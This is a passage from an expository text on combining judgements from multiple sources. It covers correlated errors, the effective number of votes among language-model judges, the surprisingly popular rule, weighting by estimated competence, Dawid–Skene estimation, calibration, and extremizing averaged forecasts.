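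The 50% limit also depends on the assumption that contamination completely hides the pot's origin. Gunn and colleagues consider two ways to relax it. If 80% of contaminated pots are British, the probability of British origin settles at 80%. If the test still works slightly on contaminated pots, confidence falls and later recovers. For example, if contaminated British pots test positive 92% of the time and contaminated Italian pots 88%, the probability of British origin peaks at 96% after six positives and drops to 77% after 23. It then rises to 90% after 50 positives and 99% after 100, because even a weak test is informative when repeated often enough.

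The paper uses only two levels of contamination, but real faults vary in strength. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends heavily on how common each strength is, and that they lacked the data to estimate this. So a listener can't tell whether unanimity is suspicious without some idea of how often working sources would all agree and how often a fault would make them agree.

### The effective number of votes

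Sources can also share some of their errors without all failing together. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that dependent sources provide as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

A common formula for that smaller number comes from survey statistics. Suppose the errors in n votes each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

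σ² × (1 + (n−1)ρ) / n.

For m independent votes, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

This m is the effective number of votes. With a correlation ρ of 0.1, 100 votes are equivalent to 100/10.9, or about 9, independent ones. Adding more voters can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

Researchers have applied the formula to panels of language models that act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent judges, and that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt, which gives 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so mixing families reduced the correlation but didn't eliminate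 it. The *SynthAVE* panel still beat every individual judge, so voting can help even when the effective number is low.

Ignoring the correlation can also change a study's conclusion. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much information as 3.5 independent ones. One comparison based on 1,000 votes passed the usual threshold for statistical significance when the analysis treated every vote as independent (z = 2.03), but not when it treated each pair of responses as one observation (z = 1.52).

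The paper adds that even a unanimous vote of the ten judges contains only 3.5 judges' worth of evidence. This claim goes further than the formula allows. As *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains, the formula describes the effect of averaging standardized errors. It doesn't give the probability that a particular unanimous verdict is right.

The Roman pot example shows how large the difference can be. Contamination is so rare that the correlation between two test errors is below 0.02, so by the formula, 20 tests are equivalent to at least 15 independent ones. Fifteen independent positives would give odds of more than 300,000 to 1 for British origin, but the correct odds after 20 positives are about 1.6 to 1.

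The effective number, like the correlation it is based on, is also a poor guide to how often a majority will be right. If average competence is 0.6 and the correlation is 0.1, competence could be about 0.75 on half of all questions and 0.45 on the rest, and the majority of a very large group would then be right only half the time. But competence could also be about 0.87 on a quarter of the questions and 0.51 on the rest, and the majority would then almost always be right.

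### Asking sources what others will say

To measure correlation, a listener needs the sources' answers to many questions. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to detect a misleading majority on a single question. Each person votes and predicts how others will vote. The rule then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

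The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, perhaps because they know it is a large and historic city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg vote no, but they expect to be in the minority. The average predicted share of yes votes is therefore higher than the actual share. The surprisingly popular answer is no, which is correct.

To see why this should work, suppose 90% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, but since it isn't, 60% do. People know these two figures but aren't sure which one applies, so their predictions of the yes share fall between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, so yes gets fewer votes than predicted and no gets more.

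The general argument is similar. An answer gets a larger share of the votes if it is right than if it is wrong, and each person predicts a weighted average of those two shares. The average prediction for the right answer is therefore too low. The proof assumes a very large group whose members share a prior, know how votes depend on the truth, and receive evidence that is independent given the right answer. It also assumes that not everyone votes for the right answer.

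Asking for confidence instead of predictions wouldn't be enough. Prelec and colleagues show this with simple models of the Philadelphia question and the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
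| Average predicted share voting yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are the same for both questions, so no rule that uses only those can get both right. The questions differ in the prior and in how votes depend on the truth. A listener who knew these could apply Bayes' rule directly, while the surprisingly popular rule takes the information it needs from the predictions.

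### How well the rule works

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, images of skin lesions and prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on trivia. The state capital questions suited the rule well because each one asked whether a state's largest city was its capital, which could easily mislead people who knew only that the city was large.

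The artworks show how the rule can correct for a shared prior. Most people assume an unfamiliar work is cheap, because most works are. When art professionals judged whether a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, each had about a 30% chance of being right, but the majority was right only about 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule lowered the share of votes needed to call a work "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

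The rule has been less successful at forecasting. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, first reported that it correctly predicted 174 of 256 American football games, compared with 172.5 for a majority vote, counting ties as half. Their corrigendum reduced that to 170, slightly below the majority's score. In one game, forecasters expected 20% of the group to pick the Cleveland Browns, and 22% did, so the rule picked the Browns, who lost. A gap that small could easily be noise, especially since the group averaged only 18 people.

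Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three further tests.

| Forecasters | Events | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 216 football games | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Students with the best quiz scores | The same games | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Online workers | 110 US election races | 79.1% | 80.0% |
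| Workers with the best quiz scores | The same races | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Workers who called themselves experts | The same races | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Mostly basketball fans | 465 basketball games | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did slightly better than the majority in all three groups with tested knowledge, but its combined lead was only 12.5 events out of 791. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. Forecasting may also be harder for the rule because nobody knows the result of a future game the way some people know the capital of Pennsylvania.

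Forecasters' predictions of what others will say can also help to combine probabilities. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) weights each forecaster by the gap between their own probability and the average they expect from others, because a large gap suggests that they have evidence others lack. Someone who says 90% and expects an average of 60% gets 15 times the weight of someone who says 60% and expects 58%. On 500 true-or-false science statements, a version of this method that also pushes the combined probability towards 0% or 100% scored 6.6 points higher than a simple average, on a 100-point scale based on squared errors.

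The surprisingly popular rule has a different problem when the sources are language models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) calculate each model's predictions from how often the models agree across many questions. They prove that the rule then favours the right answer, on average, by no more than majority voting does. They attribute this to language models having less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in human crowds. Another possible reason is that predictions calculated this way can't show that a model recognises a particular question as a trap.

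With three or more possible answers, several can get more votes than predicted. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) gives an example in which the most surprisingly popular answer is wrong. Prelec and colleagues have a version for multiple-choice questions, but it requires that people who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than other voters do.

The rule also can't correct a fault that nobody suspects. Suppose several technicians each test the same Roman pot once and predict the others' results. They know the test's usual error rates but not that some pots are contaminated. Those with a positive result expect 58% of the other tests to be positive, and those with a negative result expect 42%. If the pot is Italian but contaminated, about 90% of the tests will be positive, and the wrong answer, "British", will be both the majority answer and the surprisingly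 popular one.

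## First disputed question: are the sources as reliable as they seem?

The technicians who tested the contaminated pot relied on error rates that didn't apply to it. Sources can also misjudge their own reliability on ordinary questions. Suppose five independent observers of a hidden fair coin each report a 0.9 probability of heads, but observers like them are right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the odds they report gives 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1, a probability of 0.99998. Their actual accuracy justifies odds of only 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, a probability of 0.88.

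The average, 0.90, is close to the right answer only because two errors cancel. Averaging doesn't correct for exaggeration in the reports, which makes the result too high, and it doesn't count the agreement between five observers as extra evidence, which makes the result too low. With more or fewer observers, the errors no longer cancel.

| Observers, all reporting 0.9 | Multiplying the claims | Averaging the claims | Correct probability |
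|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.99998 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 10 | over 0.999999999 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

If the sources are too cautious, both errors of averaging make the result too cautious. Suppose five observers are right 80% of the time but report a probability of only 0.6. When all five say heads, averaging gives 0.60 and multiplying their odds gives 0.88, but the correct probability is 0.999.

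When all the sources share an exaggeration, it harms verdicts less than probabilities. It increases every vote's weight by the same factor, so the same side still wins if the prior is even. But it can reverse the verdict if the prior is uneven. Suppose the coin lands heads only 10% of the time, and two of the overconfident observers ignore this and each report 0.9 for heads. Taking their reports at face value raises the probability of heads from 0.1 to 0.9, but their real competence justifies raising it only to 0.2.

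### Shrinking the claims before adding them

A listener who knows how much the sources exaggerate can correct the reports and then add up the evidence as before. A report of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.197, but a competence of 0.6 justifies log-odds of only 0.405. Multiplying each stated log-odds by 0.405/2.197 = 0.18 therefore gives the correct probability in every row of the table.

To find this factor, the listener needs past questions with known answers, and usually chooses the factor that makes those answers most probable. Machine learning researchers often correct a classifier's probabilities this way and call the method temperature scaling, where the temperature is one divided by the factor (5.4 in this example).

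The factor should apply only to the evidence in a report, not to the prior. If it rains on 10% of days and a forecaster with no further information says 10%, multiplying the log-odds of that forecast by 0.18 would turn it into 40%. The listener should subtract the prior log-odds, multiply the remainder by the factor, and add the prior log-odds back.

By the same arithmetic, whether to extremize the average depends on the number of observers. For the overconfident observers, multiplying the average log-odds by 0.18 times the number of observers gives the right answer. This factor is 0.92 for five observers, which moves the average slightly towards the prior, and 1.85 for ten, which moves it much further away, even though the individual observers are equally overconfident in both groups.

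### One source that claims too much

A single source that exaggerates its competence can make the verdict less accurate, even when both answers are equally likely beforehand. Suppose four sources correctly report a competence of 0.6, and a fifth with the same competence claims 0.9. Log-odds weighting then lets the fifth source decide every result, as it did with the real expert among four weaker voters, and the verdict is right 60% of the time. A simple majority would be right 68.3% of the time.

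But ignoring a true claim also lowers accuracy. With the real expert, using a simple majority lowered accuracy from 0.90 to 0.786. That is a loss of 11 percentage points, compared with 8 for wrongly believing the claim in this example.

A listener who can't tell whether a source's claimed competence is true can weight its vote by its expected competence. Suppose half of the sources that claim a competence of 0.9 have it, and the other half have a competence of 0.6. The expected competence of such a source is 0.75, so its vote gets a weight of 1.10, which is 2.7 times the weight of each of the four honest sources. The best rule is then to follow this source unless all four others disagree with it. This rule is right 76.3% of the time, compared with 75% for always following the source and 73.4% for a simple majority.

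In *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove two general results about such estimates. Both results assume that the sources are independent and that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that sources with an estimated competence of 0.75 have an average competence of 0.75. One is that the accuracy a listener expects from weighted voting equals the accuracy the listener gets on average. This is because, once the weights are fixed, accuracy changes linearly with each source's competence, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. In the example, the listener expects to be right 76.3% of the time and is right that often on average.

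The other result limits how much the listener loses by not knowing the exact competences. Someone who knew whether each claim of 0.9 was true could reach an accuracy of 79.1% by following the good sources and using a simple majority otherwise. The loss is therefore 2.8 percentage points, and by the theorem it can't exceed 7.1. In simulations, Bai and colleagues found that the number of sources made little difference to the loss.

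They also suggest, from numerical examples with four sources, that underestimating a source usually does less harm than overestimating it. But with the five sources above, treating a competence of 0.9 as 0.6 did more harm than treating 0.6 as 0.9.

### Weights based on test scores

A listener who tests the sources instead of relying on their claims can mistake a mediocre source for an expert if the test is short. Suppose five sources, each with a competence of 0.6, answer five test questions. Each has an 8% chance of answering all five correctly, and there is a 33% chance that at least one will. If the listener puts the score straight into the weighting formula, a source with a perfect score gets an infinite weight and outvotes all the others.

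The raw score is unbiased in the ordinary statistical sense, because a source with a competence of 0.6 scores 60% on average. But it doesn't meet Bai and colleagues' condition, because sources that score 100% on a short test owe that score partly to luck, so their average competence is below 100%.

Berend and Kontorovich compare three ways to turn a score into a weight. They start by showing what is possible when competence is known. For n independent sources and an even prior, they define

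Φ = (p₁ − ½) × w₁ + … + (pₙ − ½) × wₙ,

where w is the log-odds of the competence p. The best weighted vote is wrong with probability at most e^(−Φ/2), and its error rate approaches zero only if Φ grows without limit. A source with a competence of 0.5 adds nothing to Φ, while a source close to 0 or 1 adds a great deal.

When competence is unknown, no rule is best for every set of competences. The simplest rule Berend and Kontorovich study is to weight each source by its test score minus one half. These weights are never infinite, so the rule works even after a single test question per source. If every source has the same competence above one half, the rule's error rate still approaches zero as the group grows. But no weight can exceed one half, so the rule can't take full advantage of one outstanding expert.

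Another rule uses the log-odds of the raw score. As the tests get longer, its guarantee approaches the one available when competences are known. But a guarantee that depends only on the observed scores requires long tests. The listener first checks whether the scores are high enough to indicate a low error rate, then bounds the chance that the scores pass this check and the verdict is still wrong. For n sources with m test questions each, this bound is n/√m, so keeping it to 5% for five sources takes 10,000 test questions per source.

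The Bayesian option shrinks each score towards what the listener expected before the test. If the listener's prior is worth a right answers and b wrong ones, the weight is

ln((a + number right) / (b + number wrong)).

The choice of prior matters when tests are short. If the listener expects competences near 0.6 and counts this expectation as 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, a perfect score on five questions gives odds of 17/8, an estimated competence of 0.68 and a weight of 0.75, which isn't enough to outvote four ordinary sources. If the listener instead treats every competence from 0 to 1 as equally plausible (a = b = 1), the same score gives a weight of 1.79, which is enough to outvote four sources that each got three questions right.

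Berend and Kontorovich prove that the Bayesian weights are the best possible if the prior is correct, although they couldn't calculate the resulting error rate. They simulated five experts whose competences were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The Bayesian weights did best at every test length, and weighting by the log-odds of the raw score overtook weighting by the score minus one half at about 60 questions per expert. In another simulation, with competences chosen to show the weakness of the simple weights, the raw log-odds beat both alternatives from about 13 questions.

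### When a simple majority is already the best rule

Sometimes a listener can avoid these estimates altogether. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, work out when a simple majority gives the same verdict as the best possible rule on every question. For an odd number of independent, equally reliable sources that are as good at recognising one answer as the other, the condition is

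error rate < prior < 1 − error rate.

The prior must therefore be between 0.4 and 0.6 for sources with a competence of 0.6, and between 0.1 and 0.9 for sources with a competence of 0.9. This condition ensures that even a one-vote lead outweighs the prior, whatever the size of the group.

The listener only has to know that the error rate falls within a range, which is much easier than measuring it exactly. Purificato and colleagues show how to check the condition using estimates when neither the error rate nor the prior is known. The strict version of their check often misses cases in which the majority is optimal, but in their simulations, putting the estimates straight into the original condition usually gave the right answer.

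Assuming that all sources are equally reliable can reduce accuracy in practice. On about 5,000 yes-or-no items labelled by online workers, majority vote was right 88.7% of the time. The best rule that treats all workers as equally reliable scored 89.1%, while a Bayesian method that estimated each worker's reliability scored 91.7%.

The condition also concerns only the verdict. Even if the majority always picks the more probable answer, its share of the votes can be a poor guide to how probable that answer is.

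### Learning who is reliable from agreement alone

Often there are no test questions because nobody knows the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem for patient records, where different observers may record the same fact differently. Its method estimates the observers' error rates and the true answers together.

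This is possible because of the link between agreement and accuracy that Parisi and colleagues use to rank sources. Suppose the two answers are equally common, and sources A, B and C have competences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so A and B agree on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of questions. A and C agree on 58%, and B and C on 54%. For any pair,

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1),

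where p and q are the two competences. The left side is 0.32 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.08 for B and C. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third leaves (2p − 1)² for source A, which is 0.64. A's competence is therefore 0.9, if A is better than chance.

Dawid and Skene's method reaches its estimates by repeated correction, using a procedure called expectation–maximization, or EM. As Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, explain, it alternates between two steps after an initial guess at the answers, such as the majority verdicts:

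- Score each source against the current answers, separately for each possible right answer, and estimate how common each answer is.
- Use those error rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each answer to every question.

Each round makes the observed reports at least as probable as before, and the process stops when the estimates settle. Dawid and Skene call it a "slow but sure" way to find the most likely error rates. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the process may settle on estimates that are better only than nearby alternatives, so a bad initial guess can lead to a bad result.

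The method also needs many reports, because it has to estimate two error rates per source when there are two possible answers, and 90 when there are ten. Simpler versions use one competence per source, and Bayesian versions start from a prior about the error rates. The original model assumes that every question is equally hard. A later method called GLAD, short for "generative model of labels, abilities, and difficulties", gives each question its own difficulty.

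The most serious weakness is the assumption of conditional independence. Suppose A has a competence of 0.9 and B and C each have 0.6, but C secretly copies B. B and C now agree on every question, and each agrees with A on 58% of questions. The same calculation gives B and C a competence of 1 and A a competence of 0.58. The method would therefore use the answer B and C share whenever A disagrees, and the three agreement rates would not reveal the mistake.

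Real sources can cause this problem without copying each other. In *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026), three language models read descriptions of grants to US universities and judged whether each grant was for research. In a sample of 651 descriptions that people also read, all three models disagreed with the human answer 3.8% of the time. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened only 0.2% of the time. If all the models misread the same kind of description, a method that uses only their answers will treat the shared mistake as reliable agreement.

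Purificato and colleagues report even worse results for the Dawid–Skene method. It was right 50.2% of the time on the 5,000 items where the majority scored 88.7%. On a task with ten almost equally common answers, it scored 10.3% and the majority 70.7%. Both Dawid–Skene scores are what guessing would give. GLAD and another related method did almost as badly on the same data. Results this close to chance may come from a poor starting point or a fault in how the methods were run, so they are weak evidence against the approach in general. On a third dataset, Dawid–Skene did better than the majority, scoring 94.0% to its 90.5%.

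### Vote shares that are too low and models that are too sure

If 101 voters, each with a competence of 0.6, split 61 to 40, the winning side has only 60% of the votes, but by the margin rule it is right with probability 0.9998.

The next table compares the winning side's average share of the vote with how often that side is right, for independent voters and an even prior.

| Voters | Average share, competence 0.6 | Majority right, competence 0.6 | Average share, competence 0.8 | Majority right, competence 0.8 |
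|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 11 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 101 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.80 | over 0.999 |

In a small group of weak voters, the vote share is too high, because three voters can easily all agree by luck. In larger or more competent groups, it is too low. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, prove that as a group of independent voters grows, its vote share becomes calibrated only if the average voter's competence approaches 1. The same holds for weighted shares, as long as no voter keeps a large part of the total weight. By contrast, the Bayesian calculation with the correct error rates is calibrated for a group of any size.

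Singer and colleagues then measured calibration on 39 sets of human judgements, including image labels, sentiment ratings and judgements of whether comments were toxic. They grouped the combined answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The vote share was mostly underconfident. Dawid–Skene, GLAD and CrowdFM (a neural network trained on artificial data), which all model the sources, were mostly overconfident. The average gaps for the four methods were between 12 and 14 percentage points.

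One would expect a method that treats estimated error rates as exact and all sources as independent to be overconfident. The amount of data seems to matter. On the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and ten judgements per item, Dawid–Skene's average gap was only 5.4 points, while the vote share's was still 12.3.

The study also compared people with language models at deciding whether a sentence follows from a short text. Each of the 800 pairs of text and sentence had ten judgements from a pool of 164 people, and eleven models, most of them small, judged the same pairs. For the human judgements, the gap was 16.9 points for the vote share and 6.8 for Dawid–Skene. But for the models, the vote share was almost calibrated, with a gap of 1.5 to 2 points, while Dawid–Skene's gap was about 9.

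Shared errors could explain the reversal. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, an eight-to-three vote is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources. That would bring the correct probability closer to the vote share and make Dawid–Skene too confident. The study didn't test this explanation, and its theorems assume independence.

### Correcting the combined probability

Singer and colleagues tried to correct each method with temperature scaling, fitted on items with known answers. On the human data, this more than halved the average gap for the three model-based methods but hardly helped the vote share. One likely reason is that a unanimous vote has a share of 100%, so its log-odds are infinite, and they stay infinite when temperature scaling multiplies them by a factor.

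Their own correction, "Soup", averages the method's probabilities with those of the vote share and Dawid–Skene, then applies temperature scaling. Averaging an underconfident method with an overconfident one should partly cancel their errors. The table gives the average gap in percentage points for the 39 human datasets and for the language models on the sentence task.

| Method | Human data: uncorrected | Scaled | Soup, then scaled | Language models: uncorrected | Scaled | Soup, then scaled |
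|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 12.0 | 10.6 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 11.9 | 8.5 |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| GLAD | 13.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| CrowdFM | 12.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |

Soup corrected vote shares better than scaling alone did on the human data, but scaling alone was slightly better for the other methods. On the six datasets with many items and many judgements per item, Soup reduced the gap for vote shares from 12.3 points to 1.9.

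With the language models, both corrections made the vote share much worse. The vote share was already nearly calibrated, so Soup had no underconfidence to cancel. Scaling may have done harm because some votes were unanimous for the wrong answer. The fitting procedure penalises such confident errors heavily, and it can reduce that penalty only by lowering the confidence of every other vote too. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that their correction has no theoretical guarantee and that they tested only two sets of language model answers.

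### Which data would show whom to trust

A short test can expose a large exaggeration. If a source claims a competence of 0.9 and has it, the source has a 96% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 test questions right, but if its competence is 0.6, the chance is only 5%. Telling 0.60 from 0.55 takes several hundred questions. In either case, the test is useful only if its questions resemble the ones the source will face.

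To compare whole rules, a listener should look at cases where they give different answers. Five unanimous reports of 0.9 are a poor test, because the average gives 0.90 and the corrected sum gives 0.88. An eight-to-two split among ten overconfident observers is much more informative. The average report for the majority's answer is 0.74, the product of the claims is 0.999998, and the sum corrected for a competence of 0.6 is 0.92. Such splits would occur on about 13% of questions, so 400 past questions would supply about 50. The majority should be right in about 37 of the 50 if the average is calibrated, all 50 if the claims are true and their evidence can be added, and 46 if the corrected sum is right.

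Calibration alone doesn't make a rule useful. Someone who answers 0.5 for every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing from the observers. The listener should therefore also use a score that rewards confidence in right answers and penalises it in wrong ones, such as the squared error.

All of these tests depend on knowing the right answers, and people may disagree about those too. In Koomullil's study, eight ways of combining the machine readings put the total value of research grants between $12.5 billion and $15.0 billion. Correcting each total with the human-labelled sample brought them within $0.4 billion of one another, so the choice of method hardly mattered. But the three people who labelled the sample agreed on only 77% of the descriptions, and switching from one labeller to another could move the corrected total by $3.9 billion.

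## Second disputed question: how much information do the sources share?

Even when every source is calibrated, a listener can't combine their reports without knowing how much their evidence overlaps. Suppose two auditors each start from a 50% chance that a company has hidden its losses, and each ends at 70%. If both relied on the same document, the second report adds nothing and the combined probability is 70%. If they relied on separate documents that are independent given the truth, the combined odds are 7/3 × 7/3 = 5.44, a probability of 84.5%.

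*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) gives the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin, and two forecasters each see a flip of it land heads. Each puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. The right combined answer is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different ones. Multiplying the odds is right for separate flips here because the forecasts are about which coin was drawn, which is already settled, unlike the next toss of a coin of unknown bias.

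### Averaging and multiplying as two ends of a scale

The two auditors' reports of 0.7 each have log-odds of 0.847. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.847, while multiplying the odds (the rule called upco) gives log-odds of 1.694. The two rules therefore differ only in the factor they apply to the average log-odds, which is 1 for averaging and 2 for upco. With n reports the factor can range from 1 to n, so ten reports of 0.7 can give a combined probability anywhere from 0.70 to 0.9998.

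When sources share only part of their information, the right factor is usually in between. Suppose the three observers of the hidden coin all say heads. Ann hears the first two observers and Ben hears the last two, so each reports odds of 1.5² = 2.25, or a probability of 0.69. Averaging their reports gives 0.69, while multiplying their odds gives 0.84 because it counts the middle observer twice. The right answer is still 0.77, which a factor of 1.5 gives.

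Ann and Ben's listener would need to know who heard whom to calculate that factor. Extremizing is a practical compromise for listeners who don't know this. They find the factor that would have worked best on past questions and apply it to the next average.

Sometimes the right answer is lower than every source's report. Suppose Ann and Ben both hear an expert with a competence of 0.9 say heads, and each also hears a different observer, with a competence of 0.6, say tails. Each reports odds of 9/1.5 = 6 for heads, a probability of 0.86. Together they have heard one strong report for heads and two weak ones for tails, which gives odds of 9/1.5² = 4, a probability of 0.80. The combined probability is lower because the evidence they don't share points to tails, and each of them had only half of it.

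Moving an average towards the prior like this is called anti-extremizing. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, a later version of the paper by Lichtendahl and colleagues, derives a rule that can move the average towards the prior or away from it. On several public datasets, the rule anti-extremized in 18% to 73% of cases. It did so more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

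### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too timid

Over many questions, though, a weighted average of differing calibrated forecasts is never calibrated itself, and it stays too close to the base rate. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove both results in *Combining probability forecasts*.

A short calculation shows why. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let p and q be two calibrated forecasts. Calibration means that Y averages p whenever the first forecaster says p, so the covariance of Y with p equals the variance of p. The same goes for q. For the simple average m = (p+q)/2, it follows that

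Cov(Y, m) = (Var(p) + Var(q))/2

Var(m) = (Var(p) + Var(q))/2 − E[(p−q)²]/4.

If the average m were calibrated, its covariance with the event would equal its variance, which could happen only if p and q never differed. When they do differ, the covariance is larger than the variance, so the event's frequency rises, on the whole, by more than one percentage point for each point that m rises.

With two observers of the fair coin, the covariance is 0.01 and the variance of the average is 0.0052, a ratio of 1.92. When both say heads, the average is 0.10 above the prior. The right answer is 1.92 times as far above the prior, at 0.69.

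Satopää and Ungar (2015) state in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that no set of information about the outcome would lead someone who used it correctly to report the weighted average every time.

The theorem describes the average over all the cases that could arise. In some of them, the right answer can still be closer to the prior than the average forecast is, so the theorem doesn't contradict the anti-extremizing example. The theorem also assumes that the forecasters are calibrated. If they are overconfident, their average forecast can be too extreme.

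### Two reasons to extremize

Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, identify two separate reasons why averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. One is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. A forecaster who ought to say 95% can err upwards by at most 5 points but downwards by much more, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. They don't pull the median that way or, arguably, the mean of the log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit.

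The other cause is that each forecaster allows for their own ignorance. Someone who has seen only part of the evidence is right to be cautious, but a listener who hears many such people has access to more of the evidence. This caution affects the mean, the median and the mean log-odds.

Baron and colleagues show that the same kind of transformation can roughly correct both distortions, with different settings for the mean and the median. Comparing the settings can in principle show how much each cause pulls the forecasts toward 50%. If the median needs no extremizing and the mean needs a lot, the cause is random error. If both need it, the forecasters probably hold different evidence.

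### A model of partial overlap

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar represent the overlap in sources' information as a number. In their model, everything anyone could know about an event is a pool of many small pieces of evidence, some for it and some against. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some part of the pool and reports the event's probability given that sum.

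In the simplest version, each of N forecasters sees the same share d of the pool, and any two of them have a proportion s of what they see in common. The best rule converts each probability to a z-score (the point on a standard bell curve with that much of the area below it), averages the z-scores, and multiplies the average by

g × √(1−d) / √(1−gd), where g = N / (1 + (N−1)s).

The number g is the formula for the effective number of votes, with the shared proportion in place of the correlation. For two reports of 0.7, the rule gives these answers:

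| Evidence in common | Each sees 20% of the pool | Each sees 40% of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Half | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| None | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The bottom row is higher than the 0.845 that multiplication gives. In this model the pool decides the event, so two forecasters who have seen separate halves of it together know everything that determines the outcome. If both say 0.7, both halves point to the event and it is certain to happen. Multiplication rests on the assumption that the pieces of evidence are separate symptoms of a fact that is already settled. It therefore gives the upper end of the scale for the hidden coin, but not for every question.

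The model also explains why extremizing tends to work. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar prove that, unless the problem is trivial, a small push away from 50% is more likely to improve the average z-score than to worsen it. The push should be larger for big, diverse groups and smaller for people who collaborate or share their sources.

To use the rule on a single event, the listener has to estimate the overlap from the reports alone. The method assumes that forecasters whose forecasts are far from 50% know a lot, and that forecasters whose forecasts are close together share a lot of information. Neyman similarly suggests that a listener should extremize less when the forecasts vary less.

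Inferring shared information from identical reports can be badly wrong. The three observers of the hidden coin all report 0.60 because their glimpses were equally poor, not because they shared one. A method that treats identical reports as complete overlap would give 0.60 instead of the correct 0.77.

### What a listener can guarantee

A listener who can't estimate the overlap can still look for a rule that does tolerably well however much the sources share. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) measure how much a rule reduces the expected squared error compared with reporting the prior. They divide this by the reduction available to someone who saw all the experts' evidence and knew how it fitted together. A score of 1 means the rule does as well as that person, and a score of 0 means it does no better than reporting the prior.

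Without some restriction, no rule can guarantee more than 0. Suppose two people each see a different fair coin, and the question is whether the coins landed on different sides. Each person reports a probability of 0.5 whatever they see. Together they know the answer, but their reports give no information about it.

Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases by requiring the experts' evidence to be "substitutes", meaning that each further piece of evidence is worth less when the listener already has more of the others. The two coins violate this condition because seeing one is worthless without seeing the other. The glimpses of the hidden coin satisfy it in the ordinary sense of diminishing returns, since the second glimpse reduces the expected squared error slightly less than the first. The theorems require a stricter version, called projective substitutes. Under a weaker version from earlier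 work, no rule can guarantee a better result than following an expert picked at random.

| Experts | Follow a random expert | Average the reports, prior unknown | Extremize the average, prior known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.520 | 0.596 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.412 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.314 |

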